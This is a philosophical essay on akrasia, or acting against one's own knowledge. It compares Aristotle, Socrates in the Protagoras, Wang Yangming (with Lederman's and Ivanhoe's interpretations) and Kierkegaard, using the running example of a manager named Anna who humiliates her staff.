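We say that a person knows something whether or not she is using that knowledge. Aristotle says it would be strange for someone to act against knowledge she is attending to, but not against knowledge she has and isn't attending to. Müller gives the example of Vrinda, who decides not to drink at a party because she has to drive home, but then gets caught up in a conversation and absent-mindedly pours herself a glass of wine.

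Aristotle then observes that applying general knowledge takes several steps, and that a person can miss one of them. His example is about diet:

- Dry food is good for every human being.
- I am a human being.
- Food of such and such a kind is dry.
- This food is of that kind.

Someone may know everything on the list except the last item, or know that too but fail to use it. He will then leave the food on his plate, although his general knowledge about diet is correct. The missing or unused knowledge can also be about the person himself. In a second version of Müller's story, Vrinda fiercely argues that nobody should drink before driving, but drinks her wine because she has forgotten that she is tonight's driver.

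Anna has to take similar steps to apply her rule to the list in her hand. She has to recognise that these people work for her, that reading someone's mistakes aloud to his colleagues humiliates him, and that this is a list of their mistakes. The unseeing Anna lacks the second step, which is a general truth. The man in the diet example lacks a particular fact, what is on his plate, and he can learn it by asking the cook. Anna couldn't learn what humiliation is by studying her list.

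McConnell (1975), in *Is Aristotle's Account of Incontinence Inconsistent?*, treats the diet case as one way akrasia happens. Moss (2009), in *Akrasia and Perceptual Illusion*, denies that it is akrasia, because a person who hasn't noticed that his food is dry has nothing to struggle with. Moss seems to be right. Vrinda is careless rather than weak, and would put the glass down if a friend said "aren't you driving?", whereas Anna, when angry, would say "I know" and go on to the next name.

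### The drunk, the beginner and the actor

Aristotle therefore adds another way of having knowledge without using it. People who are asleep, mad or drunk have their knowledge in one sense and lack it in another. He argues that akratic people must be in a similar condition, because anger and sexual desire visibly alter the body and drive some people mad.

Aristotle doesn't explain the comparison further in this chapter, but Müller and Moss both use his *Physics* to explain it. He says there that we do not describe someone who wakes or sobers up as having become a knower again, although he could not use his knowledge before. For example, a drunk doctor cannot work out a dose, but she does not have to relearn medicine once she is sober. Müller also cites the *Magna Moralia*, which may not be by Aristotle and which describes drunkenness as overcoming a person's reason for a while without expelling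 it.

Austin complained that Aristotle confused giving in to temptation with losing control. The complaint's force depends partly on how drunk the person in Aristotle's comparison is. David Charles notes that the Greek word for "drunk" in this chapter can mean merely tipsy. Müller replies that Aristotle makes the same point with a stronger word in the *Physics*, and Erginel replies that even a tipsy person is not clear-headed. Müller answers Austin better by citing Aristotle's later remark that the akratic resembles people who get drunk on very little wine. The passion need not be violent if the person has had little practice in resisting it. So even Austin's calm diner could be in this state as he takes his second portion of ice cream.

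Austin might still ask what is impaired in a man who waits politely for the dish to reach him. Erginel answers that the impairment can be selective, so a person can plan very skillfully to get what she wants while her grasp that it is wrong is clouded. Müller cannot give quite the same answer, because he thinks passion disables a person's reasoning as a whole, though he adds that she can still act well enough in other respects.

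In reply to the objection that akratic people often say they are doing wrong, Aristotle argues that saying so does not prove that they know it. He gives three examples. Drunk people recite scientific proofs and the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Beginners string together the phrases of a science they do not yet know, because it takes time for the science to "become part of" them. Actors speak their lines. Erginel imagines a first-year student who repeats her professor's claim that Plato's theory of Forms leads to an infinite regress but cannot explain why. An actor playing a philosopher might say the same sentence without knowing what it means.

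The three speakers have different histories, so each implies something different about holding a principle. The drunk had his knowledge before he drank and will have it again when he is sober. The beginner does not have it yet and needs practice to acquire it. The actor has nothing to correct, because he never asserted anything, and he is neither mistaken nor lying if he announces that he is the king of Thebes.

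The angry Anna is most like the drunk. She may think "this is vile" as she turns to page two, but on Aristotle's account the thought need mean no more to her at that moment than the verses mean to the drunk reciting them. The borrowing Anna is like the beginner, since she learned her line on a training course and repeats it correctly. The difference between them would show once the angry Anna was calm. If someone then asked whether pinning up a ranking of the staff by the coffee machine would break the rule, she would see at once that it would, while the borrowing Anna would have no idea what to say. The unseeing Anna has learned more than a beginner, because she can explain why humiliating people is wrong, but she has not absorbed the whole subject.

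None of the four is an actor, because each asserts the principle as her own. Moran's exam student is closer to one, because he knows he is not speaking for himself. The image-conscious Anna might look like an actor to a colleague who recognized her motive, but she thinks she means what she says.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle is describing one condition here or several. Sarah Broadie thinks that the speakers introduce a second kind of akratic, who sees clearly that she is doing wrong. She argues that actors feel their lines, so an akratic can feel shame while doing wrong. Erginel objects that Aristotle moves straight from the drunk to the speakers without signalling a change of subject, and that his point is that speech is weak evidence of knowledge. An actor who speaks passionately about the Forms does not thereby know more about them. Moss agrees that the akratic resembles the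 student and the actor only in saying what she does not, at that moment, know, and holds that a bodily passion causes her ignorance, as it does the drunk's. Aristotle's next step supports Erginel and Moss. When he explains how the akratic regains her knowledge, he compares her only with the drunk and the sleeper, who, unlike a beginner, have knowledge to regain.

The comparison with the beginner may still explain why Anna is vulnerable. McConnell argues that for Aristotle, fully knowing a principle includes having made it part of one's character through training. The akratic knows the principle but not the steps she must take to keep it. Aristotle observes that some people see a passion coming, rouse themselves in advance and are not defeated by it, just as people who tickle someone else first are not tickled themselves. If Anna had learned this about herself, she would email the list before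 the meeting. If she hasn't learned it, McConnell thinks Aristotle can still blame her, since Aristotle holds people responsible for ignorance that comes from carelessness.

Richard Kraut reaches a similar view through practical wisdom in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*. A practically wise person's emotions are fully in harmony with her reason, so she never becomes akratic. Kraut says the akratic's grasp of what to do can fade because it was never much of an achievement.

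Müller objects that explanations of this type cannot show why Anna lapses on Monday and recovers by Tuesday, because her training is imperfect all week. The objection holds if training is the whole explanation, but training can be combined with the comparison to drunkenness. Imperfect training could make Anna prone to lapses without making her lapse every day, just as a man who gets drunk easily is not drunk every day.

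### Two beliefs about something sweet

Aristotle next explains the akratic's action by the beliefs and desires that produce it, using what scholars call a practical syllogism. In it, a universal belief and a particular belief together lead to action. If someone believes that everything sweet ought to be tasted and that this thing is sweet, he must taste it at once, provided he is able to and nothing prevents him.

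The akratic person has two universal beliefs. One forbids tasting, for a reason Aristotle does not give, though Erginel suggests "all sweet things are bad for health". The other is that everything sweet is pleasant. The person also believes that this thing is sweet, and this belief is active. Appetite happens to be present too. According to the first belief he should avoid the thing, but appetite leads him to it, because appetite can move the parts of the body.

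The two universal beliefs do not contradict each other. Sweet things can be pleasant even if one ought to leave them alone. Only the appetite for them conflicts with the rule. In the same way, Anna can believe for years that telling people exactly what she thinks of their work would be a relief, without breaking her rule until she is angry. When she breaks it, she acts partly on a true belief about what the reading will do for her. Aristotle adds that animals cannot be akratic because they have no universal beliefs to act against.

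Aristotle still has to explain how appetite, which at first only opposes what a person knows, makes her unable to use that knowledge. Moss finds an explanation in his writings on perception and dreams. A man with a slight fever sees the cracks in the wall as animals but knows that they are not. In a higher fever, he stops noticing the mistake and gets out of bed to swat at them. Moss argues that a third helping of cake can likewise *appear* good to someone who judges that it is not. While her reason contradicts the appearance, she struggles. Once appetite has impaired her reason, nothing contradicts the appearance, and she follows it without ever believing that eating the cake is good.

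Moss's account would answer a complaint by the translator and scholar W. D. Ross, who thought that Aristotle's talk of ignorance left out the moral struggle he describes elsewhere. For Moss, the struggle comes first, and appetite wins by undermining the judgment on which the opposing desire depends. This is a reconstruction, and Moss admits that the chapter hardly mentions appearances. Müller reaches a compatible result from the text itself. He takes the passage about sweet things to describe the akratic's mind just before she acts, and the comparison with the drunk to describe it while she acts.

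### What the akratic fails to know

Aristotle concludes that the akratic, under the influence of passion, either lacks the last *protasis* or has it only as a drunk reciting Empedocles has the verses. The Greek word can mean "premise" or "proposition", and the translation affects what the akratic is said to lack. The last premise is the particular belief, such as "this is sweet", while the last proposition could be the conclusion, "I should not eat this".

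On the traditional reading, passion disturbs only the particular premise, which Aristotle calls perceptual knowledge, and leaves the universal principle alone. Aristotle says that Socrates turns out to be right in this sense, because passion does not drag about knowledge proper. This reading fits the view that people act on the principles they hold and grasp, because on this reading Anna would have acted on hers if anger had not stopped her from noticing that it applied.

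Müller raises two difficulties. The first is that the akratic supposedly lacks the particular belief "this is sweet", yet Aristotle has just said that this belief is active. It doesn't help to reply that the akratic notices the attractive feature of the thing and overlooks the forbidden one, because they can be the same feature. A man may love deep-fried food because it is deep-fried and have given it up for the same reason. The angry Anna is an even clearer case, since she wants the reading to sting, and its sting is what makes it humiliating. The second difficulty concerns responsibility. If Anna didn't notice that she was humiliating anyone, then she did not humiliate them voluntarily, but Aristotle insists that akratic people act voluntarily.

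Erginel calls the traditional reading "intellectualist" because, on this reading, the akratic is unaware that what she does is wrong. Its defenders often hold that the conclusion of practical reasoning is the action itself, so anyone who fails to act has not reached the conclusion. They rely on Aristotle's remark that a person with both beliefs *must* act if nothing prevents him. Erginel thinks this view has unacceptable consequences. Nobody could decide on Sunday what to do on Monday, or be torn between two courses of action, since concluding in favour of one would already be starting on it. Nor could anyone judge, while doing something, that they ought not to be doing it.

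He also argues that the text does not require any of this. In the next sentence, Aristotle uses the same Greek verb, "prevent", for the belief that forbids tasting, so a person's own beliefs and desires can prevent them from acting. Anna can conclude that she should put the list away and then be too angry to do it. Elsewhere, Aristotle uses *protasis* for any statement that affirms or denies something, and at least once for the conclusion of a syllogism. But Erginel grants that Aristotle generally uses it for premises when discussing syllogisms, so this evidence shows only that "proposition" is a possible translation.

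Aristotle's distinction, a few chapters later, between two kinds of akratic is a stronger reason for preferring it. Impetuous people follow their passion without deliberating. Weak people deliberate but don't stand by their conclusion, so they must have reached one. A traditional reader can reply that they reached it earlier and then lost the particular premise. But as McConnell notes, this is hard to believe when someone concludes that she should do something *now* and immediately fails to do it.

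Erginel thinks the akratic's defect concerns the conclusion. Impetuous people don't have the conclusion at all, and weak people have it only as a drunk has the verses he recites. A man on a strict diet may see clearly that he should not eat the chocolate cake, struggle, eat it without seeing this clearly, and then see this clearly again. He may struggle before and after the act, but not during it. Erginel examines the passages other scholars cite as evidence of a struggle during the act and finds that none of them settles when the struggle happens.

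In Müller's summary, David Charles holds that the akratic draws the right conclusion but holds it in an "off-color" way, without the motivation to carry it out. The Civitas Institute's *Aristotle on Acrasia* describes this as a failure of practical knowledge, rather than of intellectual knowledge or desire. Charles has also suggested that the akratic may properly grasp the particular truth without knowing it as part of a larger body of knowledge. Erginel answers that Aristotle has already refused to explain akrasia by giving the knowledge a lower rank. Lorenz (2014), in *Aristotle's Analysis for Akratic Action*, similarly proposes that using one's knowledge means grasping *why* something is true, which the akratic is temporarily unable to do. This would describe Anna if she still thinks "I mustn't" but can't currently grasp why.

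Jennifer Whiting and Martin Pickavé think the akratic loses her universal belief, so that appetite makes her forget her decision. Müller objects that this makes her forgetful, not weak. Their reading also fits poorly with Aristotle's statement that passion does not drag knowledge proper about.

On the remaining interpretation, the akratic loses nothing before she acts. It holds that only someone who acts on her knowledge has practical knowledge, so the akratic's ignorance is her failure to act on what she knows. Anna could then see with complete clarity that she was doing wrong. Kraut finds this interpretation difficult to defend because Aristotle says that the akratic's ignorance is dissolved and that she regains her knowledge (1147b6–7). The knowledge she regains can't consist in acting rightly, because by Tuesday Anna can again fully recognize that what she did was wrong, but it is too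 late for her to act differently.

Erginel adds that Aristotle calls it "strange" to act against knowledge one is using. If using knowledge meant acting on it, such a case would be a contradiction in terms, and "strange" would be an odd word for it. This argument is weaker than Kraut's, because Müller takes the same Greek word to mean "terrible because impossible".

If Kraut and Erginel are right, the four claims about Anna have to be assessed at particular times. She holds her principle throughout, and on Sunday and Tuesday she also grasps what it requires. At ten on Monday she holds it without properly grasping what it requires of her, so claim (2), that whoever holds a principle grasps it, is false of her for about an hour. Hare had to say either that she does not judge that she ought to stop or that she cannot stop. Erginel points out that Aristotle can say that she sincerely judges that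 she ought to stop before and after that hour, and can also say that she was able to resist, since he treats akratic acts as voluntary and blames people for them.

Aristotle's account may be impossible to test. If Anna says in mid-sentence that she is doing wrong, Aristotle discounts her words, and if she is perfectly calm, he can say that a slight passion was enough to cloud her knowledge. McConnell has a similar worry about his own version, since any apparent case of acting against full knowledge can be explained by saying that the person was not properly trained. He concludes that Aristotle's view is more likely to be unfalsifiable than false.

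### Regret and the person who chose

Aristotle's self-indulgent person pursues the same pleasures as the akratic person but is not akratic, because he pursues them by choice, thinking that he should always take the pleasure in front of him. Aristotle also quotes a joke that the people of Miletus are not stupid but do what stupid people do, and he says that akratic people, similarly, are not unjust but will do unjust things.

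The self-indulgent person stands by his choice afterwards and has no regrets, while the akratic is prone to regret. *Book 7* compares vice to dropsy or consumption, which are continuous, and akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits. People are also unaware of their vice but aware of their akrasia. In Anna's case, the closest parallel to the self-indulgent person is the woman who lied at her job interview and really believes that fear keeps a team sharp. She reads out the list because she thinks she should, so on Tuesday she has no reason to reproach herself unless it failed to make the team sharper.

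Aristotle says of the akratic person that "the best thing in him, the first principle, is preserved". He uses "first principle" of action to mean the end that a person acts for, which is broader than a rule like Anna's. Anna still has the aim of treating her staff decently, and following her rule is part of what that aim requires.

Anna's regret is evidence that her aim survived, because she could hardly regret the reading unless she judged it against something. The worry in the last section was that remorse may show only what she thinks by the time she feels it. Aristotle does not address this, but his view of how people acquire their ends suggests an answer. He says that people have their ends by nature or by habituation, not through argument, and habituation is slow. Anna feels sick on Monday evening, too soon to have acquired a new aim since the morning, so she most probably had the aim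 all along and was briefly unable to use it. The same reasoning applies to impetuous people, who regret what they did although they never stopped to think beforehand.

The speed of Anna's regret doesn't by itself show that she endorses what has survived of her training. The man who feels guilty about gardening on a Sunday also feels it quickly, and his guilt also comes from old training, but he dismisses it when he thinks it over. If Anna thinks over Monday's meeting, she agrees with her regret.

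Aristotle concludes that the akratic is curable and easily persuaded to change, because she already has the end that an argument about her conduct would start from. The self-indulgent person does not share that end, so there is little to argue from.

The unseeing Anna has no regrets either, since she sees nothing to regret. A colleague could explain to her what it is like to hear one's mistakes read out in front of seven other people. If she is appalled, she probably had the aim already and just didn't know how humiliating this is. If she understands him but asks why it should matter, she lacked the aim as well.

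## Whether real understanding guarantees action

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nothing can overpower knowledge, so a person who lapses did not have it. Aristotle agreed only in part, because he thought that someone who lapses has the right knowledge and soon recovers the use of it. Much later, the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming and the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard made claims similar to Socrates', though Kierkegaard added a reservation that changes the claim substantially. If Socrates is right, Anna did not really understand "never humiliate the people who work for you" while she was reading out the list, whatever she said about it.

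The claim that real understanding guarantees action is worthless if "really understands the rule" means "understands the rule and keeps it". Nobody who really understands the rule would then break it, but only because the definition excludes anyone who does. On that definition, telling Anna that she read the list because she didn't really understand her rule adds nothing to the fact that she read it. The same objection can be made to Hare's claim about sincere assent. Real understanding can explain what Anna did in the meeting only if someone could tell whether she had it without first checking what she did.

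### Overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras* (352–358), Socrates says that most people think of knowledge as a slave that anger, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They say that a man can know what is best and be able to do it, but do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates asks them what they mean by being overcome by pleasure.

Socrates begins with food, drink and sex. People call some of these pleasures bad because they lead to illness and poverty, which are painful and put an end to other pleasures, not because they are pleasant at the time. Exercise, military service and surgery are painful at the time, but people call them good because they later bring health and safety. So Socrates argues that, by most people's own account, "good" and "pleasant" name the same thing, as do "bad" and "painful", if we count later effects too.

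Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in the popular explanation, which was that a man does something bad, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him. The explanation becomes that he does it because good overcomes him. Socrates imagines a rude questioner who laughs at this and asks whether the good in the act was worth the bad. It cannot have been, or the man would have made no mistake. So he accepted more bad in return for less good. Socrates thinks that nobody would make that exchange if he saw the amounts correctly, just as nobody knowingly pays ten coins for five, so the man must have misjudged the amounts.

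A pleasure available now seems greater than an equal pleasure next year, just as an object looks bigger and a voice sounds louder from close up. If people's welfare depended on choosing longer things over shorter ones, Socrates says, they would be much safer relying on a skill of measuring than on how things look. Appearances make people keep changing their minds and regret their choices, whereas measuring would show them the truth and so take away the power of appearances. He concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, the lack of a skill for measuring pleasures and pains.

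This claim isn't true by definition, because we can test whether someone has the skill of measuring without looking at how they act. Someone with the skill gives the same estimate however near or far in time the act is. A colleague could ask Anna on Sunday, at ten on Monday, and again on Tuesday how the relief of reading out the list compares with the harm it does. If her answer shifts towards relief on Monday and back on Tuesday, she lacks the skill, and Socrates has explained her lapse. George Ainslie's work on people's preference for sooner rewards suggests that such shifts are common.

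The angry Anna's answer doesn't change. She still says, with the list in her hand, that the reading isn't worth it. Socrates could reply that her answer on Monday is just words, but he would be discounting the evidence that made his claim testable.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that nobody would knowingly take the smaller good. Someone who has measured two towers and found them equal still sees the nearer one as taller, but if asked, she correctly says they are equal. Her knowledge is enough for a correct answer, but it may not be enough for a correct choice if Alfred Mele is right that nearness can make her want something more without changing her estimate of how good it is. In that case it isn't absurd to say that a smaller good overcame her.

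The step also seems more convincing if there is only one kind of good. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates accepts that good is pleasure or only borrows the view from the people he is refuting. Without that view, Anna is giving up decency for relief, and the two have no obvious common unit, so her choice looks less like an arithmetic mistake than exchanging ten coins for five would.

### Wang Yangming and the hateful odour

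Wang Yangming (1472–1529) was a philosopher, general and statesman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* explains that in his time, people entered government by passing an examination on the Confucian classics as interpreted by the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200). Many careerists learned to repeat the approved account of virtue without thinking about it. Zhu Xi's followers held that one must know what is right before acting. Wang thought that this produced bookworms who studied ethics but never lived by it. In 1509 he began to teach "the unity of knowledge and action".

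Wang Yangming's student Xu Ai objected that everyone knows they should be filial, that is, devoted and respectful to their parents, but many people aren't. In the reply, translated in *Conceptions of genuine knowledge in Wang Yangming* (Lederman, 2021), Wang says that selfish desires have already divided these people's knowledge from their action. He tells Xu, "No one has ever known but failed to act", and says that people who seem to know but don't act do not yet know.

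Wang supports this with several examples. Someone who smells a hateful odour hates it at once, without first deciding to. A man with a blocked nose may see the stinking thing in front of him and not hate it much, because he does not know the odour. People know pain, cold and hunger only if they have felt them. In the same way, Wang says, a person knows filial piety only if he has at some point acted filially, and being able to say some filial words is not enough.

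The last remark fits the Anna who borrows very well. It is harder to apply to the encyclopedia's case of a student who copies an essay and tells the honour panel that he knew it was wrong but badly wanted an easy A. Zhu Xi would have believed him, but Wang would say the student did not know it was wrong.

The examples of pain and hunger don't establish this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they show at most that a person must have had an experience *at some point* to know what it is like. A man who has just had lunch still knows what hunger is. Likewise, the student may have learned what is wrong with plagiarism years ago, perhaps when a friend copied his work, and still know it while he copies.

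The odour is a better example, because here the knowledge and the reaction happen together. But Wang counts *hating* the odour as action. In that sense, someone who smells a full rubbish bin and hates it has acted, even if she stays on the sofa because she can't be bothered to take it out. The angry Anna who thinks "this is vile" while she turns to page two is in much the same position. Wang's example supports a close link between knowing that something is bad and being repelled by it, but Xu had asked about people who do nothing for their parents.

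Wang allowed that it can help to talk about knowing and acting separately, since some people act on impulse and need to hear about knowing, while others speculate endlessly and need to hear about acting. But he also made the practical argument that people who think they must finish learning before they act never begin. The encyclopedia calls this perhaps his most compelling line of argument. It is a good reason to *teach* that knowledge and action go together, but it doesn't make the doctrine true, since an exaggeration would also get such people to act.

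### The villager and the tiger

The idea of an elevated kind of knowledge predates Wang. Cheng Yi (1033–1107), a founder of the Neo-Confucian movement to which both Zhu Xi and Wang belonged, explained it with a story that Ivanhoe (2022) retells in *The Introspective, Perceptual, and Spontaneous Response Models of Wang Yangming’s Philosophy*. Villagers hear that a tiger is attacking people nearby. Everyone is alarmed, but one man, whom a tiger had once mauled, reacts quite differently from the rest. All the villagers know that tigers are dangerous, as even a child does, but according to Cheng Yi, only this man has *genuine* knowledge of it.

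The other villagers have no false beliefs about tigers. They could list the same dangers as the mauled man and might even know more about where tigers sleep. He differs from them in how he feels when he hears the news, and an observer could see this in his face before he did anything about the tiger. So the story gives a way to recognize understanding that doesn't depend on what he does later.

It also suggests that the Anna who doesn't notice the humiliation may lack experience of it. If a manager had once read out her mistakes in front of her colleagues, she might recognise humiliation in a level voice at once, and with a jolt.

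Yet this kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee action. A man who has had thirty terrible hangovers knows hangovers the way the mauled villager knows tigers. He may wince at the thought of tomorrow morning and still pour another glass. If a follower of Cheng Yi replies that the man can't really know what a hangover is like because he is still drinking, the follower has changed the test of real knowledge from a feeling to the act itself.

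### Knowledge without inner conflict

In the seventeenth century, Wang Fuzhi made the complaint about definitions against Wang Yangming, saying that what his predecessor called knowledge was not knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman tries to answer it in *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming* (2022). He argues that Wang Yangming had an account of genuine knowledge that doesn't mention action. On this account, genuine knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental events, free from a certain kind of inner conflict.

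The account begins with *liangzhi*, a faculty resembling conscience that Wang thought everyone has. Whenever a person has an inclination, meaning a brief episode such as a sudden urge to help or hurt someone, her *liangzhi* automatically knows whether it is good or bad. Even a thief's *liangzhi* knows that he ought not to be a thief. Wang's evidence is that petty people who will stop at nothing still feel ashamed and hide their faults when they meet someone virtuous. But since he also denies that people have genuine knowledge while they act badly, genuine knowledge must require more than this automatic knowledge.

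Lederman finds the missing condition in an argument from Wang's *Questions on the Great Learning*, a late statement of his views. Suppose that Anna, as she picks up the list, feels a brief inclination to put it away. The inclination is good, and her *liangzhi* knows this. In Lederman's reconstruction, Wang would then reason as follows:

- If Anna does not wholeheartedly love this inclination, she turns away from it and diminishes it.
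- If she turns away from it and diminishes it, she takes it to be bad.
- If she takes it to be bad, she does not have the higher form of knowledge that it is good.
- So if she does not wholeheartedly love it, she does not have that higher form of knowledge.

Anna then both knows that the inclination is good and takes it to be bad. Lederman compares her to a Chinese speaker who always pronounces "zh" correctly, with her tongue towards the back of the palate, but who believes, when she thinks about it, that she puts her tongue against her lower front teeth. In a sense she knows where her tongue goes, but she also believes it goes somewhere else. A speaker who gets it right both in practice and on reflection knows it better. We can see this difference between the speakers without asking whether either of them is virtuous.

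On Lederman's account, a person genuinely knows filial piety when she has an inclination to do something that is actually filial, her *liangzhi* knows that this inclination is good, and she does not also take it to be bad. Wang would have to argue for the link between this knowledge and action, so his doctrine is more than a definition.

Lederman suggests, more tentatively, that wholeheartedness links understanding to action. An inclination is wholehearted when no other inclination conflicts with it. Someone who wants to keep her parents cool in the summer heat, but also wants to leave them sweltering and go hiking, does not have a wholehearted inclination to cool them, even if she stays. On this suggestion, Wang would hold that people who are free from conflicting verdicts about their good inclinations have those inclinations wholeheartedly, and that people with wholehearted inclinations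 act virtuously.

If only people with wholehearted inclinations act filially, then the woman who gives up her hike to stay with her parents does not. Yet most people would say that she did what a good daughter should, and some would admire her more for giving up the hike. The doctrine sets a very high standard for acting well, which makes it easier to maintain that everyone who acts well is free from inner conflict.

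The account also offers little help to someone who hopes that better understanding will produce better conduct. Lederman points out that, on his reading, genuine knowledge results from a state of mind that produces virtuous action, and doesn't drive the action or even make it easier. He also thinks Wang would probably have regarded acting against one's knowledge as extremely common, since everyone who voluntarily does wrong knows better through their *liangzhi*. On this reading, the doctrine denies only that akratic people have the elevated kind of knowledge, though it is usually taken to deny akrasia itself.

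Scholars also disagree about how long genuine knowledge lasts. Lederman (2024), in *Précis and Response to Comments from Liu, Wilson, and Angle*, holds that a person genuinely knows filial piety if and only if she is acting filially at the time, though he denies that the knowing and the acting are the same event. Stephen Angle thinks Wang meant something more lasting: whoever genuinely knows filial piety will act filially whenever the situation calls for it. Lederman argues that his own reading fits better with Wang's claim that people come to know filial piety only *by* acting filially, because a lasting tendency doesn't usually arise by being exercised. A glass, for example, doesn't become fragile by breaking. He admits that one key passage, which suggests a longer-lasting state, is a real problem for his reading.

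Suppose that on Friday Anna discusses a nervous engineer's mistake with him in private, and does so wholeheartedly. On Angle's reading, if she genuinely knows on Friday how to treat her staff, she will also treat them properly on Monday. On Lederman's, she can genuinely know it on Friday but not on Monday, so her understanding on Friday doesn't guarantee that she will treat them properly in Monday's meeting.

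### Ivanhoe's criticism

Philip J. Ivanhoe, another scholar of Wang, objects that Wang blames moral failure on self-centred thoughts and desires, never on conflicting beliefs. In Wang's view, these thoughts and desires obstruct a faculty that would otherwise respond correctly by itself. Ivanhoe also argues that freedom from conflict is not enough for genuine knowledge. A person who is indifferent to her parents has no conflict about them, but she obviously doesn't have genuine knowledge of filial piety. Consistent beliefs can also be false. A walker who is sure that one direction is north, and doesn't believe that it is also south, may be heading east.

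Lederman's definition can deal with both cases. The indifferent daughter has no inclination to do anything filial, so there is no good inclination for her *liangzhi* to recognise. Wang describes *liangzhi* as knowing, and nobody can know what is false, so the walker's mistaken belief about north is not a case of it. Freedom from conflict improves knowledge a person already has, and Lederman does not claim that it creates any.

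Ivanhoe's argument from Wang's examples is stronger. Wang uses the hateful odour to explain genuine knowledge, and the odour is out in the world, not in the mind of the person who smells it. Lederman has to treat it as an *analogy* for genuine knowledge and not as an instance of it. He has some evidence for this, since Wang once told a correspondent who dwelt too long on the words "lovely sights" that he was mistaking the finger for the moon. Ivanhoe proposes that genuine knowing is a single, seamless process of perceiving a situation, interpreting it, assessing it and acting. He thinks Wang made his more dramatic statements, such as that people who don't act don't know at all, to push students into practice.

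If Ivanhoe is right, asking Wang Yangming for a sign of knowledge other than action misses his point, because acting is part of what he means by genuine knowing. But then Wang Fuzhi's complaint is fair. Hearing the doctrine may well have made students behave better, but the doctrine would still not explain why Xu Ai's acquaintances neglect their parents.

Ivanhoe also disputes the translation of the passage Lederman relies on most. In Lederman's translation, Wang says that a person who turns away from a good inclination "takes" what is good to be bad. Ivanhoe prefers "treats what is good as bad". A person might treat a good inclination as bad just by ignoring it, without believing anything about it, and then the conflict wouldn't be between beliefs. In *Response to Ivanhoe*, Lederman (2022) replies that the other translation would make no difference. On his reading, the person in the passage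 really does regard the good thing as bad, unlike someone who treats a man as a friend while secretly disliking him. Regarding it as bad involves something like an ordinary belief, such as the belief that one is out of eggs.

Lederman also denies seeing Wang as chiefly a theorist of knowledge. He says that his first published paper discussed at length why Aristotle thought blood was hot, but that he wasn't claiming Aristotle mainly cared about blood.

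His reply about the translation seems right, since "treating as bad" can hardly mean mere pretence here. But it doesn't follow that Wang's claim is true of everyone who turns away from a good inclination. The angry Anna feels an urge to put the list away and pushes that urge aside. She need not regard the urge as bad, even for a moment, and might well describe it as the only decent thing she felt all morning.

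### When the better motive loses

The case of the angry Anna raises a general difficulty for the view that understanding guarantees action. Even if understanding always brings some motivation with it, that motivation can be too weak to make someone act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with another of Wang's examples, loving a lovely sight, which in Chinese suggests sexual attraction. Finding someone attractive involves being drawn to them, but plenty of people who are drawn to someone do nothing about it because they are married, shy or in a hurry, and nobody concludes from this that they didn't really find the person attractive.

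Wang's answer is that if Anna did not act on her motive to put the list away, another motive must have opposed it, so her inclination was not wholehearted and her knowledge was not genuine. This is consistent, but it considerably weakens the interesting claim, which was that understanding overcomes temptation. If genuine knowledge requires that no motive oppose the good one, a person who has it has no temptation to overcome, and it is not surprising that they act on the good motive.

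Lederman could reply that genuine knowledge requires freedom from conflicting verdicts, not from conflicting motives, and that Wang argues from the first to the second. The argument depends on the step from turning away from an inclination to judging it bad. Lederman mentions Wang's remark that judging right and wrong "is just loving and hating" as a possible reason for this step. If judging something bad and turning away from it are the same reaction, the step holds. But then freedom from conflicting verdicts hardly differs from freedom from conflicting motives, and genuine knowledge loses most of the independence that Lederman wanted for it. If they are different reactions, the angry Anna can have one without the other.

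### Kierkegaard's weeping listener

In *The Sickness unto Death*, first published in Danish in 1849, Kierkegaard (1941, English translation) discusses Socrates's view that wrongdoing is ignorance. His subject is sin, but much of what he writes about understanding applies to people of any religion or none.

Kierkegaard describes a man who is moved to tears when he reads or hears about self-denial and the nobility of sacrificing one's life for the truth. A moment later, the man is working as hard as he can to help a falsehood win. Kierkegaard also describes an orator who defies all the powers of hell in a heart-rending speech and then runs away from the slightest inconvenience. He finds it infinitely comic that a man can understand the right thing well enough to say it, and then show by doing the wrong thing that he has not understood it. He sees nothing deeply comic in people who once believed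 that the earth stood still, because nobody at the time knew better.

Kierkegaard concludes that there are two kinds of understanding. A person can understand a truth well enough to explain it and be moved by it, or understand it in such a way that she lives by it.

Another of Kierkegaard's characters insists that he fully understands how Christ lived as a poor and despised servant. Yet he takes great care to live comfortably and respectably, and thanks God that everyone honours him. Kierkegaard asks Socrates whether this man can possibly have understood what he claims to. But he can't bring himself to treat the man as a hypocrite, because that doesn't fit his experience. Presumably he had met such people and thought they meant what they said.

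The weeping listener is a problem for the idea, suggested by the story of the tiger, that feeling is the mark of real understanding. He feels strongly, but perhaps he has the wrong feeling, since he weeps at how noble self-denial is, not at the prospect of denying himself anything. Similarly, Anna could be moved by a film about a bullied clerk without thinking of her own meeting. But if the listener had trembled at the prospect of denying himself something and then betrayed the truth anyway, a determined Socratic would still say that he hadn't understood. The two kinds of understanding would then differ only in what the person does. Kierkegaard sees that the Socratic view protects itself from ever being wrong by judging whether people have understood by whether they do the right thing.

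### How the will obscures what a person understands

Kierkegaard thinks Socrates left out the will. Socrates had nothing to say about how a person gets from understanding something to doing it. In pure thought there is no gap between the two, because thought takes no time, but an actual person needs time to act, and her understanding can change in that time.

Kierkegaard writes that if a person does not act as soon as she knows what is right, her knowledge loses its urgency, and what she wants begins to matter. If she doesn't want to do what is right, she will seldom do the opposite immediately. She is more likely to put the matter off until tomorrow. Meanwhile her understanding grows less clear, until she agrees that what she wanted to do all along is quite right. Kierkegaard suspects that a great many people spend their lives this way, working on and off to obscure the ethical understanding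 that would require something of them, and distracting themselves by learning about other subjects.

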